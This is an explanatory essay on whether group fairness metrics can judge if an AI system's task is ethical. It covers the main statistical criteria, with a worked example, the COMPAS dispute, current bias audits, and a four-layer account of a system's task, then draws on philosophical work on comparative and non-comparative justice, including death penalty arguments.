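# Whether group fairness metrics can judge whether an AI system's task is ethical

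## How group fairness metrics work

Group fairness metrics are statistics that compare an AI system's outputs or errors across demographic groups. An employer might use one to check whether a screening tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Can such a check also show that the system's task, meaning what its makers built it to do, is morally acceptable?

Group fairness metrics belong to algorithmic fairness, a field that began in computer science and now includes philosophers and lawyers. Most of them apply to classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes, usually two, such as borrowers expected to default and borrowers expected to repay. Developers train a classifier on past cases whose outcomes they know, and the quantity they train it to predict is called the target variable. Many classifiers first produce a score, such as an estimated probability of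 default, and then flag everyone whose score passes a threshold.

A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic that discrimination law covers. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), written for British civil servants, lists the characteristics covered by the UK's Equality Act 2010, which include age, disability, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation. Deleting the characteristic from the data rarely prevents discrimination, because other details reveal it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) cites these "redundant encodings" as the reason a classifier that never sees race can still sort people by race. Group fairness metrics therefore measure a classifier's results rather than its inputs.

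### Right and wrong flags

Some classifiers flag people they predict to have a trait, such as a disease. A true positive is a flagged person who has the trait, and a false positive is a flagged person who does not. A false negative is someone with the trait whom the classifier missed. Everyone else is a true negative. "Positive" only means flagged, which may lead to an interview if the classifier is a hiring tool or an investigation if it is a fraud detector.

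Three rates follow from these counts. The base rate is the share of a group that has the trait. The true positive rate is the share of people with the trait whom the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom it flags. People confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* incorrectly defines it that way. The share of flags that are wrong has a different denominator, which is all the people flagged rather than all the people without the trait. Much of what follows depends on this difference.

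### The main criteria

A denotes a person's group, Y = 1 means the person has the trait, and Ŷ = 1 means the classifier flags them. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the probability that the classifier flags a member of group a. Each criterion requires parity, meaning that a probability of this kind is equal or nearly equal across all groups.

**Demographic parity** holds when each group has the same flag rate:

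P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

A looser version of demographic parity, which its proponents link to an "80% rule" in American legal writing, allows a gap as long as one group's selection rate is at least four fifths of the other's. Hardt and colleagues reject demographic parity because a firm could satisfy it by selecting the same proportion of each group but choosing qualified applicants from one and unqualified applicants from the other. They also object that if the groups differ in the trait being predicted, even a perfectly accurate classifier would fail the test. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, thinks the criterion suits hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify when the aim is to predict crime.

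**Equalised odds**, the replacement that Hardt and colleagues proposed, holds when the groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Equalised odds compares people who have the same outcome. In lending, for example, the chance of getting a loan should not depend on race among people who would repay, or among people who would default. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that requires this only among people with the favourable outcome, here those who would repay. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalised odds, and a classifier that flags everybody or nobody satisfies it trivially.

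**Predictive parity** starts from the flag and asks how often it is right:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Statisticians call this probability the positive predictive value. If it is 80% in one group and 50% in another, a flag is much weaker evidence about a member of the second group, so anyone acting on flags has a reason to treat the two groups differently.

Calibration is a related criterion that applies to scores. Under Chouldechova's definition, people with the same score must be equally likely to have the trait, whichever group they belong to. Other writers add that the score must equal that likelihood, so three in ten people who score 0.3 have the trait. A system can satisfy calibration without satisfying predictive parity. Suppose the scores are accurate in both groups and the threshold is 0.5. If the flagged members of one group all score 0.9 and those of the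 other all score 0.6, flags are right 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second.

There are many other group fairness metrics. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) sets out eleven criteria, many of them similar to these. There is a separate dispute about whether failing any of them proves that a system is unfair.

### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 members each, and 50% of group A and 20% of group B have the trait. These percentages are the groups' base rates. The classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups.

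In group A, 500 people have the trait and the classifier flags 400 of them. It also flags 100 of the 500 who lack it. In group B, it flags 160 of the 200 people with the trait and 160 of the 800 without it. Equalised odds holds because the classifier flags 80% of people with the trait and 20% of people without it in both groups. Demographic parity fails because it flags 50% of group A and 32% of group B. Predictive parity fails because its flags are correct 80% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B.

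False flags make up a larger share of group B's flags because fewer of its members have the trait, not because anyone treated the group carelessly. The same 20% false positive rate applies to more people without the trait, so it produces more false flags, while the same 80% true positive rate applies to fewer people with the trait, so it produces fewer correct ones.

The last two columns below show the results group B would need in order to match group A on one of the other criteria instead, with the true positive rate held at 80%.

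| | Group A | Group B, equalised odds | Group B, predictive parity | Group B, demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the trait | 500 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| False flags | 100 | 160 | 40 | 340 |
| Flag rate | 50% | 32% | 20% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5% | 42.5% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 50% | 80% | 32% |

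Predictive parity would require cutting the false flags in group B from 160 to 40. A person without the trait would then be four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Making this cut without missing more people who have the trait would require better evidence about group B than about group A. With evidence of the same quality, the developer could only raise the threshold for group B, which would miss more of them. Demographic parity would require 180 extra false flags in group B, and two in three flags in that group would be wrong.

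### Why the criteria conflict

Some algebra shows that these particular numbers are not to blame. If p is the base rate, the flag rate is:

flag rate = false positive rate + p × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The flag rate is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 for group A and 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.32 for group B. When the groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their flag rates can be equal only if the classifier flags people with and without the trait equally often, which makes it no better than chance.

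For predictive parity the relevant equation is Chouldechova's, where PPV stands for the positive predictive value:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

Fix the PPV and the true positive rate at the same values in both groups, and the false positive rate has to move with p. So if base rates differ, a classifier with predictive parity must have unequal false positive rates, unequal true positive rates, or both. The way out is a classifier whose flags are never wrong, since the right-hand side is then zero in every group. (One whose flags are always wrong would also escape.)

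Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores. They asked for calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people with the trait, and the same average score in both groups for people without it. A score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. If the base rates are equal, the easiest way to meet the conditions is to give everyone the same score, which is useless. Even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. These limits also apply to human predictors, such as a judge who estimates risk by intuition.

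### The COMPAS dispute

Researchers proved these theorems in response to a public argument about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. It bases the score on a questionnaire that covers topics such as past arrests, work and housing, but not race. Northpointe sold the tool to American courts. In Broward County, Florida, officials used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial.

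In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. Its reporters had obtained two years of Broward County scores through a public records request and matched them to later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 7,214 defendants. It treats a medium or high score as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been flagged. White reoffenders were more likely than Black reoffenders to have been rated low risk (48% compared with 28%).

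Northpointe replied that this was the wrong test, and that the right one was whether flagged defendants reoffended at similar rates regardless of race. COMPAS did well by that standard. In ProPublica's own tables, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants went on to reoffend. Flores and colleagues also defended the tool, arguing that it was calibrated. ProPublica answered that a score might look unbiased to the judges who use it, but that things "look very different" to defendants it wrongly labels as future criminals.

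Both sides' calculations were roughly correct. In ProPublica's data the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so, as Chouldechova pointed out, a score that satisfied predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. But the gap did not have to be this large. According to her equation and ProPublica's counts, the Black false positive rate would still have been about 1.4 times the white one if COMPAS had caught the same share of reoffenders in each group and its flags had been as reliable as they were. The actual ratio was 1.9, and the rest of the gap arose because COMPAS caught 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones.

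*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made an error in assembling its two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica's central finding rested. A false positive rate, for example, is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so the number of reoffenders in the sample does not affect it. Predictive values do depend on the mix, so the 63% and 59% that supported Northpointe's defence are probably both too high.

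According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this controversy "jumpstarted" the literature on algorithmic fairness and led many researchers to assume that some formula must be central to judging whether an algorithm is fair. Some researchers do not accept that assumption.

### How auditors use the metrics now

Researchers still use COMPAS data to test fairness methods. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) tests a new auditing method on the Broward County records, along with standard datasets on students and German borrowers. Anyone with suitable data can compute the metrics using free toolkits such as AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, although *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that users must put together the rest of an audit themselves.

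Group fairness metrics are commonly used in hiring. An outside firm, BABL AI, audits the software that Eightfold sells for matching candidates to jobs, to satisfy the bias audit requirement of a New York City law. Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) reports that its matching model passed, including on tests for disparate impact by gender and by race or ethnicity. Eightfold is describing its own product, but its *Responsible AI* (2026) also states that a later audit, signed in July, "does not certify that the model is bias-free".

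Tests of the facial recognition software used by British police come closer to measuring equalised odds. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* covers software that compares faces in a video feed with a watchlist. It measures how often the software identifies people who are on the list and how often it wrongly matches people who are not, and compares the results by ethnicity, age and gender. Such comparisons can reveal large gaps. *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* (Quinn, December 2025) reports tests of a different system, which police use to search the Police National Database. Its false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical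 Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the problem earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

Some public bodies treat the results of fairness metrics as one consideration among several. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to flag requests for advance benefit payments that may be fraudulent. In its 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP weighed the statistical disparities together with the scale of the fraud, the safeguards around the model and the delays claimants face.

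People disagree about how much an audit should guarantee. The auditors of Eightfold's model would not even vouch that it was unbiased. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), by contrast, says that audits "should establish formal assurance that algorithms are legal, ethical, and safe".

### What goes into a metric

Hardt and colleagues call a fairness criterion "oblivious" if one can check it from the joint statistics of outcomes, groups and predictions alone. Every criterion defined above is oblivious. They regard this as a practical strength, since companies often keep their models and training data secret. ProPublica, for example, could analyze COMPAS without seeing its formula.

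In the worked example the whole record comes to eight numbers. Group A has 400 true positives, 100 false negatives, 100 false positives and 400 true negatives, and group B has 160, 40, 160 and 640. All the percentages in the table come from these counts or from altered versions of them. To produce the counts, an auditor needs the following for each person:

- the group they belong to;
- the outcome, meaning whether they have the trait, as the target variable records it;
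- the prediction, meaning the score or flag that the system gave them.

Demographic parity needs only the group and the prediction.

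## What is meant by an AI system's task

The data behind a group fairness metric do not record why anyone wanted the prediction, or what happened to the people the system flagged. Both are part of the system's task, which has four layers:

- the goal, meaning what the people who run the system want to achieve with it;
- the target variable, meaning the quantity the system predicts or maximises;
- the action that follows from its output;
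- the people it is applied to and the institution that applies it.

### Predicting who will drop out

Many American colleges try to predict which of their students will drop out. About 1,400 were turning to such tools, according to APM Reports' *Under a Watchful Eye* (2019). One of the best known is Georgia State University, which tracks more than 800 measures to find students at risk and get them help, according to BigDATAwire (2016). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates there by 7 percentage points. Georgia State also encourages some students to switch majors, which may get them a degree but rule out the career they had planned.

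In 2015 Simon Newman, the president of Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland, wanted a list of likely dropouts for another purpose. *Mount President's Attempt to Improve Retention Rate*, an article in the student newspaper The Mountain Echo, describes a survey that his office wrote for new students. In an email the night before they took it, Newman wrote that he wanted 20 to 25 people to leave by 25 September. The university would count its students on that date to calculate its retention rate, so anyone who left earlier would never appear as a dropout. He expected the rate to rise by 4–5%. The deadline passed without staff supplying any names. Newman later denied aiming to "kick out" students for doing badly, and the chairman of the board called the newspaper's account grossly inaccurate. The survey was a questionnaire, but a trained AI model could have produced the same kind of list.

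Wisconsin's education department ran a third kind of system from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 facts about each student to estimate that student's chance of graduating from high school on time. Liu and colleagues report that schools got little guidance on how to use the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what the schools did with them.

| | Georgia State | Mount St. Mary's (planned) | Wisconsin |
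|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | More graduates | A higher reported retention rate | Fewer dropouts |
| Target variable | Dropping out | Leaving in the first year | Graduating on time |
| Action | Advice, sometimes a change of major | Departure before the count | Left to each school |
| People and institution | Students at a public university | New students at a private university | Pupils in grades 6 to 9 at public schools |

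Georgia State and Newman's plan have nearly the same target variable, but a wrong flag has very different consequences for the student. A student whom Georgia State wrongly flags has an unnecessary meeting with an adviser, whereas under Newman's plan the same student could have lost a university place. When a colleague warned him of this, Newman replied, by the colleague's account, that there would be "some collateral damage". Correct flags under his plan would have been no better, since they would have picked out the students who most needed help.

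The survey included questions about depression, learning disabilities and family finances. Some faculty members objected to collecting the answers without telling students that the university might use them to decide whom to push out. *The Questions Developed to Cull Students* (Jaschik, 2016) reports that they saw nothing wrong with reaching out to students who were struggling.

The institution can matter as much as the action. Liu and colleagues compare predicting whether a defendant will reoffend with predicting whether a patient will return to hospital. These are almost identical as statistical problems, because both concern the chance that someone who has been released will return. But a judge sees the score before deciding whether to release the defendant, and a high score can lead to jail. A hospital uses its score after discharge to decide which patients to offer extra support. The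 doctor and patient also want much the same outcome, while the judge and defendant may not.

### Turning a goal into a target variable

College records don't show which students a college could help, so someone has to decide what to predict instead. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, study problem formulation, the work of turning a goal into a question that a model can answer. For example, an employer who wants "good" salespeople may settle for predicting sales figures because those are easy to measure. Health systems have predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs because they already had the bills.

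One of the two researchers spent six months as a data scientist at an American company and observed a project at a subsidiary the researchers call CarCorp. CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads, and the staff agreed that a good lead was someone a dealer could finance. The plan was to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve their loan.

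But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, so there was too little data to train on. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. The business analysts pointed out that applicants with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. The data scientist could not build a model that separated people near that cutoff much better than chance, and the company eventually halted the project.

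Throughout, the team could say that it was improving lead quality, but someone with a score of 480 went from having some chance of reaching a dealer to having none. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that the first version was better. Matching would have given more people a chance, but it would also have repeated any prejudices behind the dealers' past decisions. The cut-off might have introduced dealers to people they used to overlook. Nobody on the team discussed any of this, and the choice depended mostly on the available data and the price of buying more. This was one project and it never launched, though the researchers saw similar dynamics in others at the company.

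The choice of target variable can also change the results of a fairness test. *FairTargetSim* (2024), an interactive tool, demonstrates this with hiring. Users define a good employee in two ways, and the tool trains a model on each definition and shows how the two models differ in fairness and performance.

Sometimes the goal itself looks objectionable. Passi and Barocas discuss "financial-aid leveraging", in which a university predicts how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. Instead of giving one poor student a $20,000 scholarship, it can offer $5,000 each to four richer students who will pay the remaining $15,000 a year. Over four years, those students would pay $240,000 in total. One writer they cite argues that the goal was wrong before any data was used. Another thinks that data mining encourages universities to pursue such goals. Passi and Barocas reply that both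 overlook the steps between setting the goal and mining the data, when people decide what counts as a good student and how to weigh money against diversity. If they are right, reviewing a project's goal at the start is not enough, because the goal can change later even if people still call it by the same name.

### From prediction to action

A person often decides how to act on a system's prediction. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes the "framing trap", the mistake of testing for fairness in only part of the system that is supposed to be fair. For example, a developer might guarantee that a risk tool's recommendations will not differ by race beyond some limit. Judges follow some recommendations and override others, so the guarantee does not cover who goes to jail.

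Suppose a tutoring scheme uses a model that flags 80% of future dropouts in each of two groups, so the true positive rates are equal. If advisers call every flagged student in one group but only half of those in the other, 80% of future dropouts in the first group get help and 40% in the second, although the model's rates are still equal. Selbst and colleagues therefore recommend defining the system to include the people who use the tool as well as the tool itself.

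Even if advisers act on every flag, they may be helping the wrong students. Liu and colleagues argue that many supposed prediction problems are really intervention problems, and explain the difference with two examples. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to predict rain, because they already know what umbrellas do. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how much better the patient would do with it than without it. Tutoring is more like the drug. A dropout model usually estimates risk, but a college that wants to prevent as many dropouts as possible needs to know the benefit:

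risk = P(drops out without tutoring)

benefit = P(drops out without tutoring) − P(drops out with tutoring)

Suppose tutoring cuts the risk of dropping out from 90% to 85% for one group of students and from 50% to 20% for another. Tutoring 100 students in the first group would prevent 5 dropouts, and tutoring 100 in the second would prevent 30. A college that ranks students by risk would tutor the first group.

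This happened in an American scheme that predicted how long unemployed people would stay on benefits and sent those predicted to stay longest to compulsory job services. A 2003 study by Black and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues discuss, found that people at moderate risk gained the most. There can still be good reasons to select people by risk, since it is easier to estimate and some people think the worst off should come first even if they gain less. But that is a moral position, and a developer who just trains a model on past dropouts has adopted it without arguing for it.

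Actions also affect whether predictions come true. If a college expelled every student it flagged as unlikely to graduate, every flag would prove correct, whereas excellent tutoring would help many flagged students graduate. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however much the predictions influence them, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

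### Working, being even-handed and being permissible

People often confuse whether an AI system works, whether it treats groups evenly, and whether anyone should be doing its task at all. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that debates about AI ethics tend to overlook whether the system works. They collected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology failed and caused harm. Some products had engineering faults, some broke down in real conditions, and some did less than their sellers claimed.

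Hiring software can treat groups equally without working. A tool that picked 30% of applicants at random would satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds, apart from chance variation. Raji and colleagues note that audits of hiring tools focus on whether selection rates satisfy the four-fifths rule and rarely mention whether the tools predict anything useful. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check this. Journalists who tested one video interview tool found that adding a bookshelf to the background raised the candidate's score considerably.

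Raji and colleagues ask first whether a product works, since one that does not has no benefits to weigh against its harms. That is a good reason to reject broken products, but "works" is hard to define without mentioning a goal. Newman's plan would have worked very well as a way to raise the retention rate, but not at all as a way to help students finish their degrees. Raji and colleagues consider three definitions and find fault with each. The first, fitness for the intended use, is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. The second, doing what the vendor promised, is inadequate because a product can do so and still not solve the problem. The third, meeting the expectations of everyone affected, is too broad because it brings in the rest of ethics.

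Sometimes the task itself is at fault, and no better product could fix it. The clearest example in Raji and colleagues' review is software that claims to detect criminality from a person's face, because there is no plausible connection between the two. They also suggest that predicting crime may be impossible in practice, since accurate records of when and where crimes occur do not exist. A system's inability to do its task is a reason not to use it, but it may not be the only one. Even if someone discovered a facial feature that predicted crime, it would still be doubtful whether the police should stop people for having it.

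Whether a task is permissible is therefore a separate question, even when a system works and is even-handed. Narayanan asks whether it would have been just to jail people before trial because of a forecast if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. He does not answer, but he thinks the debate is important and that attention to disparities has crowded it out. Selbst and colleagues see a similar gap in technical work on fairness, where researchers start with a model and gradually consider more of its context, so they never get to the question of whether anyone should have built it.

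### Narrow and broad descriptions

An engineer may say that a social media feed's task is to rank posts, and a critic may say that it is to keep teenagers watching. Both can be right, but hardly anyone objects to ranking posts, so the description chosen can strongly affect whether people judge the task ethical.

People described the same events at Mount St. Mary's in different ways. According to its introduction, the survey would help students "discover more about yourself". Newman's email was about getting people to leave. WBEZ's *Mount St. Mary’s president resigns in the wake of “bunnies” comment* describes a plan to invite students to leave early with a refund. The board wrote about intervening early to help students succeed.

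Stating all four layers removes much of this freedom. If engineers train a feed to maximise watch time and the company runs it on teenagers' accounts, "keep teenagers watching" only combines the target variable with the people. But "make teenagers anxious" describes an effect of the feed, not part of its task, unless the company wants them to be anxious. That effect may still be a strong reason not to run the feed.

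The goal is the hardest layer to determine, because people can misstate it and colleagues can disagree about it. Asking what the operators would count as failure helps. For example, a president who wanted every new student to succeed would have been dismayed if 20 had left in September.

Computer scientists often use "task" more narrowly, for a type of problem such as classification. Selbst and colleagues point out that this lets engineers apply the same method to predicting reoffending, predicting loan default and identifying bad employees. This definition is useful for sorting methods, but it is too abstract to support a moral verdict. "Predict who will drop out" is not much better, because the predictions could be used to choose students for tutoring or for expulsion. Judging the whole deployed system, on the other hand, covers too much, because it includes how accurate and even-handed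 the system is. A good plan to offer tutoring would then look like a bad idea if the system overlooked half the students who need it.

Here, a system's task means all four layers in a particular deployment, leaving aside how well or how evenly the system performs. Judging the task means asking whether this institution should do this to these people for this purpose. If a college starts expelling students based on its tutoring model, it has given the model a new task without changing any code. Wisconsin's system may have had a different task in each school.

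A system's performance can still affect whether its task is ethical, because some tasks are acceptable only if mistakes are rare. Jailing people based on a prediction is a likely example. How rare the mistakes must be is a moral question about the task, but whether a particular system meets that standard is a question about its performance.

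## Wrongs of unequal treatment and wrongs that need no comparison

A student who lost her place under Newman's plan could have made two complaints. If most of the students who left had been women, she could have said that the university treated women worse than men. She could also have said that no university should push out a newly admitted student to improve a statistic. Pushing out just as many men would have answered the first complaint but not the second, because she would still have lost her place.

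Treating someone worse than others without good reason is a comparative wrong. A non-comparative wrong, such as punishing someone for a crime they did not commit, is wrong regardless of how others are treated.

### Feinberg's distinction

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg set out this distinction in "Noncomparative Justice" (1974). People have long defined justice as giving everyone their due, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* traces to a sixth-century code of Roman law. Feinberg pointed out that what a person is due is sometimes "determined independently of that of other people" (quoted in the encyclopedia's entry on algorithmic fairness) and sometimes depends on how they stand in relation to others.

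A gold medal is due to the fastest runner, so a judge has to compare the runners. An innocent defendant is due an acquittal whatever happened in other trials. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman uses the example of school grades, which may or may not require comparison. A teacher who grades on a curve might give an A to the best tenth of the class, so each student's grade depends on how the others did. A teacher with a fixed standard can grade one essay without reading the rest. If that teacher fails a good essay, the student has a complaint even if every other good essay failed too.

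A rough test of whether a wrong depends on comparison is to imagine everyone suffering the same treatment and ask whether any complaint remains. The test is rough because identical treatment can itself be unequal. Reviewing Hellman's work for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend scholarship, Aziz Huq gives the example of a state that jails a guilty person and an innocent one alike. The state has not treated them as equals, since only one did anything to deserve jail. So even a comparative judgement needs a moral standard for which differences matter.

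Some writers use "fairness" only for questions about how people are treated relative to one another, and "justice" for the rest. Two people who disagree about whether a bad task is "unfair" may therefore differ only in how they use the word.

Group fairness metrics work by comparing groups. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) observes that nearly all the ideals in the field are comparative too, which makes them "insensitive to legitimate claims of non-comparative injustice". One attempt at a non-comparative metric, *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021), imagines an expert auditor who judges what result each person ought to get, and compares the system's results with the auditor's. This avoids comparing people with one another but requires an auditor who already knows what each person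 is due. It also covers only the results that the auditor looks at. For example, an auditor may decide which defendants merit a high risk score without deciding whether a high score should lead to jail.

### Can discrimination be a non-comparative wrong?

Hellman argues in *Two Concepts of Discrimination* (2016) that American judges use both a comparative conception of discrimination and one she calls independent, even though discrimination looks like the clearest example of a comparative wrong. A law discriminates in the comparative sense when it fails to treat people as equals, and in the independent sense when it denies someone the treatment that person is entitled to.

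Hellman's main example of the independent conception is the view that governments must ignore race altogether. On that view, a public university wrongs an applicant by considering the applicant's race, regardless of how it treats other applicants. Hellman does not hold this view, but she thinks it explains how some judges reason. She finds the same structure in rulings against sex stereotyping, which she reads as protecting each person's right to define their own gender identity.

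Simons (2016), in *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice*, replies that discrimination means drawing unjustified distinctions between people, so it must be comparative. A white applicant who opposes affirmative action objects that his race put him behind someone else. "Take away that disadvantage and the complaint evaporates," Simons writes. He then tries to construct a case in which a government uses race but disadvantages nobody. In it, the tax authority makes Black taxpayers file on 1 April and white taxpayers on 15 April, then swaps the dates every year. Simons finds this troubling, but he thinks the main reason is the history of racial categories in America, which makes it a concern about inequality.

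In *Defending Two Concepts of Discrimination*, Hellman replies that Simons conflates three questions: how people word their complaint, what one has to look at to decide whether they were wronged, and what value lies behind the rule. Her claim is only about the second. If the law fixes the sentence for an offence at five years, one needs only that rule and an offender's sentence to tell whether the sentence was right. Legislators may have fixed the sentence to reduce racial disparities, so equality can be the reason for the rule even though nobody has to compare offenders to apply it. A right to health care can work the same way. Hellman accepts that the rejected applicant notices his treatment because others were admitted, but on the view she describes, their admission is not what makes it wrong.

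Hellman's answer shows that a right can serve equality without being comparative. It does less to show that a right to have one's race ignored is such a right, because it is hard to explain what is wrong with the tax dates without mentioning how the races have stood in relation to each other. For judging AI systems, though, the useful question is the one she asks about which facts one has to look at. A metric can only help assess a complaint that depends on the facts it measures.

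The distinction also affects the remedy. Simons describes a judge who may choose any sentence from five to ten years, and who gives one offender five years and another ten for identical parts in the same crime. The judge can correct the inequality by lowering the longer sentence or raising the shorter one, though raising it would be a form of levelling down, in which the better-off person loses and nobody gains. But if the law entitles an offender to five years and the judge imposes seven, the only remedy is to reduce the sentence to five. Simons adds that an entitlement can allow a range, so an offender who is due between three and five years can be given any sentence within it.

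Hellman and Simons also disagree about arbitrary treatment. Hellman imagines a university that foolishly favours applicants who wear glasses. In her view, the university commits a non-comparative wrong by restricting the other applicants' liberty for no good reason, but it does not treat them as inferior, so their disadvantage is just bad luck. Simons replies that the university could easily foresee the disadvantage and end it, and asks what Hellman would think of a judge who gave someone a longer sentence because she disliked their hair. Simons has the stronger argument, since an applicant without glasses could reasonably make both the comparative and the non-comparative complaint.

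Narayanan reports that a video interview tool gave candidates higher scores when they had a bookshelf behind them, and also when testers digitally added glasses. An ordinary bias audit would miss the effect of glasses unless wearing them correlated with race or sex. Fazelpour and Lipton make the general point that fairness metrics compare only protected groups, as if no other comparison could matter.

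Non-comparative judgements have their own difficulty, which is that they require a view about what an institution is for or what it owes people. Hellman, among others, has raised this problem. In *Equality and Unconstitutional Discrimination* she considers the idea that racial discrimination in admissions violates a liberty, such as a freedom to choose a legal education in which race plays no part. A court that accepted this would have to decide whether race is relevant to education, and therefore what education is for. Saying that an AI system's task wrongs people requires a similar judgement. For example, to say that a university should not push out struggling students, one needs some view about what universities owe the people they admit.

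### Unequal executions

The American death penalty is a good test of the distinction because both sides accept that courts apply it unequally to some extent but disagree about what follows. Ernest van den Haag, a professor of jurisprudence who defended the penalty, wrote that in the mid-1980s the United States had about 20,000 homicides a year, courts sentenced fewer than 300 murderers to death, and no more than thirty had been executed in any recent year. Opponents said that race, money and chance did much to determine who was executed.

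Van den Haag (1986) argued in *The Ultimate Punishment* that this was no reason to stop executions. He thought a state would do no injustice to the people it executed, even if it executed guilty Black murderers and spared guilty white ones, or drew lots among the guilty. "Guilt is personal," he wrote, and a murderer is no less guilty because another murderer escaped. In his view, the injustice is that some of the guilty escape, so the state should execute more of them. He did not deny that discrimination would violate the Constitution, or that a more equal distribution of the penalty would be desirable.

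The argument has three premises:

1. An execution is just to the person executed if that person deserves it.
2. What a person deserves depends on what that person did, not on what happens to others.
3. The people whom the state executes deserve it.

If what people deserve does not depend on what happens to others, then executing more people cannot make an undeserved execution deserved, just as sparing other murderers cannot make a deserved one undeserved. Van den Haag accepts this, since he thinks that how a punishment is distributed does not change its moral quality. Stichter (2014) likewise concludes in *The Structure of Death Penalty Arguments* that applying an inherently immoral punishment without arbitrariness would not make it acceptable. If courts sentenced one in every hundred innocent defendants to death, whatever their race, the false positive rates would be equal, but each person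 sentenced would have as much to complain about as if they were the only one.

The philosopher Stephen Nathanson rejects the first premise. In an example that Stichter recounts, a teacher catches three students plagiarising and punishes only one. Nathanson thinks this is unjust to the student, even though she deserved it, and that a teacher who cannot punish all three should punish none. Van den Haag would presumably say that she got what she deserved and the other two were lucky. Intuitions about the case differ, but even if Nathanson is right that a deserved punishment can be a comparative wrong, it does not follow that an undeserved punishment becomes just when everyone gets it.

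Nathanson's other argument disputes the third premise but not the first two. He made it in response to an earlier version of van den Haag's case, and he treats it separately from complaints about unequal treatment in *Does It Matter if the Death Penalty Is Arbitrarily Administered?* (Nathanson 1985). He argues that legal analysis and empirical studies should weaken anyone's confidence that the courts can tell which murderers deserve to die. If we cannot be confident that the people we execute deserve it, he concludes, we should not execute anyone. Nathanson complains that van den Haag never distinguished this argument from others about arbitrariness, and so never answered it.

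Whether the argument succeeds depends on where the arbitrariness comes in. Stichter points out that a court first decides whether a defendant's crime is grave enough for the death penalty, then whether to impose it. If arbitrariness affects only the decision to show mercy, van den Haag can still say that everyone executed deserves it. But poor defendants often have bad lawyers, who may fail to show that a client's crime was not a capital one. In the 1980s the Texas courts repeatedly appointed the lawyer Ron Mock, who rarely contested or even investigated cases. So many of his clients ended up on death row that part of it became known as the "Mock Wing". If one of them was not guilty of a capital crime, executing more rich murderers would not have made his sentence just.

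In this argument, the wrong is executing someone who does not deserve it, and the gap between rich and poor is only evidence of that wrong. Equal results would be much weaker evidence that courts avoid it, because they could be careless with everyone.

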